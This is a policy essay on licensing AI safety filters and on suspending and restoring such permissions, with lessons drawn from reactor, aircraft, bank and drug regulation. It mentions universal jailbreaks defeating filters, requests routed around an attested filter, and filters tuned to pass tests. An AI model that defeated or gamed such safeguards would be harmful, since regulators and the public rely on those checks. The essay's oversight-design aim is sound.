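In Jin and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe messages. The enclave could have issued a valid signature for every message the filter missed. Such a signature proves that the filter ran, and the researchers warn developers not to advertise that as proof of safety.

A new jailbreak doesn't change a filter's fingerprint. Suppose the approved filter blocks 2,997 of 3,000 attacks in June, and somebody finds a universal jailbreak in September. The September signatures are still valid. They let inspectors trust that tests on their own copy of the filter apply to the live service. Inspectors can then attack the copy every week to learn whether customers still get the protection that the permission requires.

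### Automated pollution monitors in China

Before the Chinese government automated its air-quality monitors, local officials could influence the readings and had a career interest in reporting clean air. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after automation in cities that automated on different dates. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. Automating a monitor does not make the air dirtier, so the earlier figures had almost certainly been too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the false figures had left people less protected.

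This is evidence that automation made the figures more accurate, but it doesn't show that automation made the air cleaner. Someone can still distort an automated monitor's readings by cleaning the air around it, just as a developer can route dangerous requests around an attested filter.

An AI regulator that introduces automatic checks should expect some records to get worse at first, even if the safeguards haven't changed. It could use the first few months to establish a baseline and penalise developers in that period only for faults they fail to repair. Otherwise, developers would have a good reason to oppose accurate measurement.

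## Restricting, suspending and restoring a permission

If inspectors prove that a filter has failed but nobody acts on their report, the public can remain unprotected. Regulators of reactors, aircraft, banks and medicines have had to decide which permissions a company should lose after a bad result and what it must prove to regain them.

### The colour code for American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated every reactor each quarter since 2000, using its inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen performance indicators that plant owners submit, as Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) explains. NRC colours each finding by its safety significance, with green for very low, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. The colours place the reactor in one of five columns of a table that NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2021)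 calls the Action Matrix.

| Column | Typical trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two whites | The owner investigates the cause, and the NRC checks the investigation |
| 3 | Three whites or one yellow in the same area of safety | The NRC also looks for the problem elsewhere in the plant |
| 4 | One red or several yellows | Outside review of the plant's safety culture, a written list of improvements, and possibly a shutdown order |
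| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will run the plant safely | Shutdown order |

Officials can depart from the matrix, but the agency's most senior manager has to approve each departure and tell the commissioners. This makes it harder for officials to treat a company leniently without anyone noticing.

If an indicator returns to green but the owner hasn't dealt with the cause, the NRC can continue its extra attention by opening a finding of the indicator's previous colour. The finding stays open until the owner passes another inspection. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to a developer that raises its score by tuning its filter to the test.

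The earlier system rated reactors only about once every two years. Poor performers could go on a "Watch List", but the Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *Reactor Oversight Process* that the NRC then did little except observe them. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years. The colour code brought earlier warnings and predetermined responses, though the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) still found reactors "loitering" in the poorer columns. It praised the NRC's handling of Palo Verde in Arizona, yet all three reactors there spent more than four years of the decade outside the best column.

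### Davis-Besse

The colour code failed badly at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the lids of reactors like this one and wanted them inspected by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, preferred to wait for its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. A few weeks after the plant shut down, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

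The plant's indicators had been green. One of them tracked coolant leaks, but this leak was well under the one gallon a minute that the plant's licence allowed from unknown sources. There were other signs, such as air filters that clogged with rust so fast that staff changed them every other day, but no indicator counted clogged filters.

The NRC's inspector general later concluded that officials had accepted the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Better indicators might have made the danger clearer, but staff had already been worried enough to draft an order.

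FirstEnergy replaced the lid with an unused one from a cancelled plant. The NRC allowed a restart only in March 2004, after it had also reviewed the plant's other equipment and its management, and it required yearly outside assessments for the next five years.

### The limit on Boeing's output

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The FAA grounded similar planes within hours. On 24 January, it announced separate conditions for returning the planes to service and for allowing Boeing to expand production (FAA, 2024).

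Each of the 171 grounded planes could return to service once mechanics had inspected the panel's bolts and fittings and repaired any damage. The first were carrying passengers again three weeks after the accident. But the FAA held MAX production at 38 planes a month and wouldn't allow an increase until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems.

Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said there was "no goal, no timeline" for the agency's plan to oversee Boeing's improvements, Airways reported. The plan did include six indicators that it could monitor in real time, such as the hours workers spent redoing faulty work and the jobs still unfinished when a plane left the factory.

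The FAA raised the limit to 42 planes a month in October 2025. Before the next increase, Boeing tried out its production system at 47 a month, then completed a final "capstone review" with the agency in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* (2026). The FAA said its inspectors had reviewed the production lines extensively, but it didn't specify in its statement what results Boeing had needed.

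Boeing has permission to build more planes than it currently can. In late October it was still raising production from 42 to 47 a month and expected the increase to take until early 2027, AviationPros reported. Its chief executive said in September that the company couldn't make wings fast enough, according to CNA's *Boeing will not reach 737 production target until early 2027* (2026). Output was also below 38 for much of 2024, partly because of a strike. It is therefore hard to tell how much the limit itself changed Boeing's behaviour.

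The FAA also may not have been able to judge Boeing's progress well. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found those processes ineffective. An official can't sensibly relax a limit without a reliable way to check whether the problem has been fixed.

### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

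Employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The scandal became national news in September 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets.

Before the limit could end, the order required Wells Fargo to write plans for better board oversight and risk control, get the Federal Reserve to approve them, carry them out, and pass an independent review. The order called for that review by September 2018, but the limit lasted until June 2025. The order also required a second outside review after the limit ended, to check whether the improvements had lasted.

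Existing customers kept their accounts, so the Federal Reserve could keep the limit in place for seven years without cutting them off from their bank. During the pandemic in 2020, it let Wells Fargo exclude emergency loans to small businesses from the limit. That exception was reasonable because it helped outsiders without releasing the bank from the rest of the order.

A growth limit doesn't remove the original danger. A bank with poor controls can go on mistreating its existing customers. The FAA dealt with this at Boeing by grounding the suspect planes as well as limiting production.

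### Medicines approved on incomplete evidence

The EU can authorise a medicine for an unmet need before the company has complete evidence. This conditional authorisation lasts one year, and the company has to apply for renewal and report on the studies it still has to complete. In the United States, accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while further trials continue. That approval stays in force until somebody withdraws it.

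American companies have often been late with the missing evidence. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined 104 accelerated drug approvals whose confirmatory trials were incomplete. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date, in one case by nearly 12 years.

Withdrawal can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a large trial found that it didn't work. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. In December 2022, during the dispute, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the withdrawal process.

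A yearly expiry date hasn't made Europe's drug regulators much tougher. They granted 30 conditional authorisations in the scheme's first ten years and revoked none. In September 2023 the EU's expert committee recommended against renewing Translarna, a treatment for a severe muscle-wasting disease. The European Commission asked the committee to reconsider, and the authorisation didn't end until March 2025. Families had few alternatives and wanted to keep the drug.

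An authorisation's expiry date may matter less than whether the company cooperates, as the blood cancer drug Blenrep shows. The drug failed a confirmatory trial in November 2022. Its maker began withdrawing it in the United States that month, at the FDA's request, but the EU authorisation lasted until early 2024. Blenrep returned to the European market in 2025 after new trials showed that it worked in combination with other medicines.

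An AI developer has less excuse than a drug company for missing evidence. A drug trial can take years because researchers have to wait to see whether patients live longer, but testers can run thousands of attacks on a filter within days. An AI regulator could therefore refuse to renew a permission until it has the new test result.

| Case | Trigger | Speed of the first restriction | Proof required for return | Result |
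|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Hole in the reactor lid | Officials delayed a planned shutdown by about seven weeks | Repairs, and reviews of other equipment and management | Restart after two years |
| Boeing, grounded planes | Panel blew out | Hours | Inspection of each plane | First planes back in three weeks |
| Boeing, production | Same accident | 19 days | Satisfactory indicators and FAA reviews | Permission for higher output in stages from October 2025 |
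| Wells Fargo | Mistreatment of customers | 17 months after the scandal broke | Approved plans, carried out, and an outside review | Limit ended after seven years |
| Makena | Failed trial | Four years | None attempted | Permanent withdrawal |
| Translarna | Evidence of benefit still lacking | 18 months after the first recommendation | None accepted | Authorisation ended |

### Why officials hesitate

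The fastest decision in the table was to ground the planes. A panel had blown out in front of passengers, so nobody could deny the danger, and airlines could move many travellers to other planes. In the slow decisions, the danger was uncertain or thinly spread, and customers would notice the loss at once. An official who suspends a chatbot because its filter is weak will face complaints from millions of users and businesses the same day. Leaving it on sale will most likely cause no disaster that week, and will give the company no reason to complain.

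Customers also come to depend more on a product over time. Boeing had orders for more than 6,200 commercial planes in the spring of 2026, and airlines couldn't easily get the planes elsewhere. A company whose customer service runs on one AI model may need weeks to move to another. Developers know this, so the threat of suspension is weaker.

A regulator's threat is more believable when the consequences are smaller, because officials can impose them without punishing everyone. If 1 percent of a chatbot's users ask about advanced biology, blocking that subject after a failed test doesn't affect the other 99 percent, so the regulator can do it the same afternoon. Customers can also prepare for restrictions. A regulator could require developers to keep an older, approved model ready as a replacement and to rehearse the switch once a year.

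### Steps for an AI model

| Step | What users lose | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer users | Access for people the developer hasn't checked | The model is safe with known customers but not with everyone | Approved customers can leak or misuse it |
| Blocked functions | Answers on one subject, or one tool | A single filter fails | The block also needs a filter to recognise the subject |
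| Fallback to a weaker model | Quality on risky requests | The danger comes from the newest model's abilities | Attackers may get round the switch |
| Halt on new releases | Nothing they already have | Missed retests, late repairs | Leaves the current danger in place |
| Full suspension | Everything | Narrower limits don't work, or the developer has deceived inspectors | Officials hesitate to use it |

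Restrictions on a permission serve different purposes, so they can't all be ranked on one scale of severity. Blocking functions protects the public immediately, while halting releases gives the developer a reason to repair the cause. After a serious failure, the regulator should usually impose both kinds of restriction, as the FAA did with Boeing. A halt on releases should also cover new models for the developer's own staff.

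The regulator should publish the combinations in advance, as the NRC does. For a biological weapons filter that may let through no more than 3 of 3,000 secret attacks, a made-up version might read:

- From 4 to 30 attacks get through: the developer has a week to repair the filter and can't release new models in the meantime.
- More than 30 get through, or somebody publishes a universal jailbreak: a weaker approved model answers all biology questions within 24 hours.
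- The developer can't make that switch work: it limits the model to customers it has checked.
- The developer hides a failure, or misses the deadline for limiting access: full suspension.

A filter can narrowly miss the limit by chance, so the first consequence should be mild enough to impose on a developer that was merely unlucky.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

A developer should be able to find out in advance what it has to maintain and, if it loses its permission, why. Anthropic could find out neither with Fable 5. The US Administrative Procedure Act already generally requires federal agencies to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending the licence, except where the holder acted wilfully or where public health or safety requires faster action.

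The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict between speed and fairness in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York's racing officials suspended a horse trainer after his horse tested positive for a drug. The court accepted that they could do so without a prior hearing, but found that the state had to offer a prompt one afterwards. The same approach suits a failed filter test quite well. The regulator could restrict the model immediately, give its reasons within a day, arrange a retest within three days, and let the developer appeal to an independent panel within a week.

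An appeal shouldn't lift the restriction by itself. Otherwise a developer could appeal every time and leave a broken filter running until the hearing. At nuclear plants, a finding still counts while the owner appeals it.

A regulator's missed deadline shouldn't decide a case by default. *Certified Safe* recounts that the drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a new medicine. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug disaster. If the regulator misses its deadline for retesting an AI filter, an outside tester could run the test instead, and the restriction would stay in place until the result arrives.

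### The free-speech objection

Companies could argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from licensing AI models. A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a "prior restraint", and American courts distrust such rules. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts would probably protect text people produce with language models, but not model weights. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on either point.

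Mark and Scher's answer is mainly procedural. Courts have accepted licensing schemes that affect speech when the standards are clear, the agency decides promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government has to justify a refusal. A scheme that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, whatever the speech is about, may not need these protections.

A filter against biological weapons is harder to defend on that ground because it targets a particular subject. A court might then apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the restriction to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive this test, but Mark and Scher point to one that did, a ban on material support for terrorist groups. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2010, even as applied to teaching those groups peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government didn't have to prove that an attack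 was imminent.

Critics could fairly object to certifying a whole model. They could say that safety training has side effects, so a rule about weapons may also change what a chatbot says about politics. The objection is weaker against a condition on a separate classifier, because the developer can adjust the classifier without retraining the chatbot. A limit on how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, like the one in China's standard, would also help show that the rule is narrow.

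An upkeep condition requires the developer to show that its safeguard works, but the courts' test puts the burden of proof on the government. A regulator could meet both requirements if the developer had to put its safeguard through a published test and, after a failure, the regulator had to prove to a judge that the test was fair and that the safeguard had failed it. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that a disaster was coming.

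This scheme needs a new law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has clear authority to license AI models, and that courts now expect Congress to authorize agencies explicitly on questions this large. They also worry that agencies write rules too slowly for AI. The law could set the pass mark and the procedure, and let inspectors change the attacks without a new rule each time.

### Testing more than the fault

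When a developer has fixed the jailbreak that caused its suspension, there is a good case for testing only the fix before restoring its permission. The developer knows exactly what to do, customers get the product back quickly, and officials can't keep adding demands. The grounded Boeing planes returned to service on these terms, which were suitable because each plane had a specific part that mechanics could check.

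The same test would have been far too narrow for Boeing's factories. The missing bolts came from a production system in which workers could remove a panel without recording it. During an audit in early 2024, the FAA recorded 23 cases in which employees didn't follow a process or lacked the skill for it, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). In a survey that May, only 47 percent of the Boeing employees who answered agreed that schedule pressure didn't make their team lower its standards.

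The Davis-Besse reactor provides stronger evidence. While it was shut, engineers found that debris could have clogged its emergency cooling system after an accident. This fault was unrelated to the lid, so a restart test limited to the new lid would have missed it.

If lapses share a cause, finding one is evidence of others. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, and each safeguard has a 30 percent chance of having lapsed at a careless developer and a 2 percent chance at a careful one. Before any test, the chance that a particular safeguard has lapsed is about 5 percent. Once inspectors find one lapse, the chance that the developer is careless rises from 10 to about 63 percent. The chance that each other safeguard has lapsed rises to about 20 percent, which is high enough to justify testing them.

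But if a new jailbreak defeats every company's filter, it affects careful and careless developers equally, and the chance for the other safeguards stays at about 5 percent. How much the developer has to retest should therefore depend on why the safeguard failed. After a new jailbreak, the developer should have to pass the ordinary test for that filter, with new attacks as well as variations of the known one, and show that the filter doesn't block too many harmless requests. If the developer skipped a retest, secretly loosened a cutoff or misled inspectors, it should also have to pass tests of its other important safeguards and an outside review of how it manages them.

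Blocked functions can return as soon as the filter passes its test, but the developer can release new models only after the wider review. The developer could restore full service in stages, perhaps starting with a tenth of its users, with a new test at each stage. Boeing's production increases work in much the same way.

The wider test risks endless delay. Wells Fargo waited seven years, and an official who dislikes a company could always find another weakness in its "culture". The NRC limits this risk by writing down what a plant in the fourth column must do to leave it, in terms "as clear and objective as possible". When an owner fails a follow-up inspection, the next one covers only the inadequacies listed in the report. After the plant leaves the column, the NRC can continue some extra oversight for two years, including up to 200 hours of inspection. An AI regulator should give the developer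 a similar list within days of the suspension, and add to it only if inspectors find a new fault.
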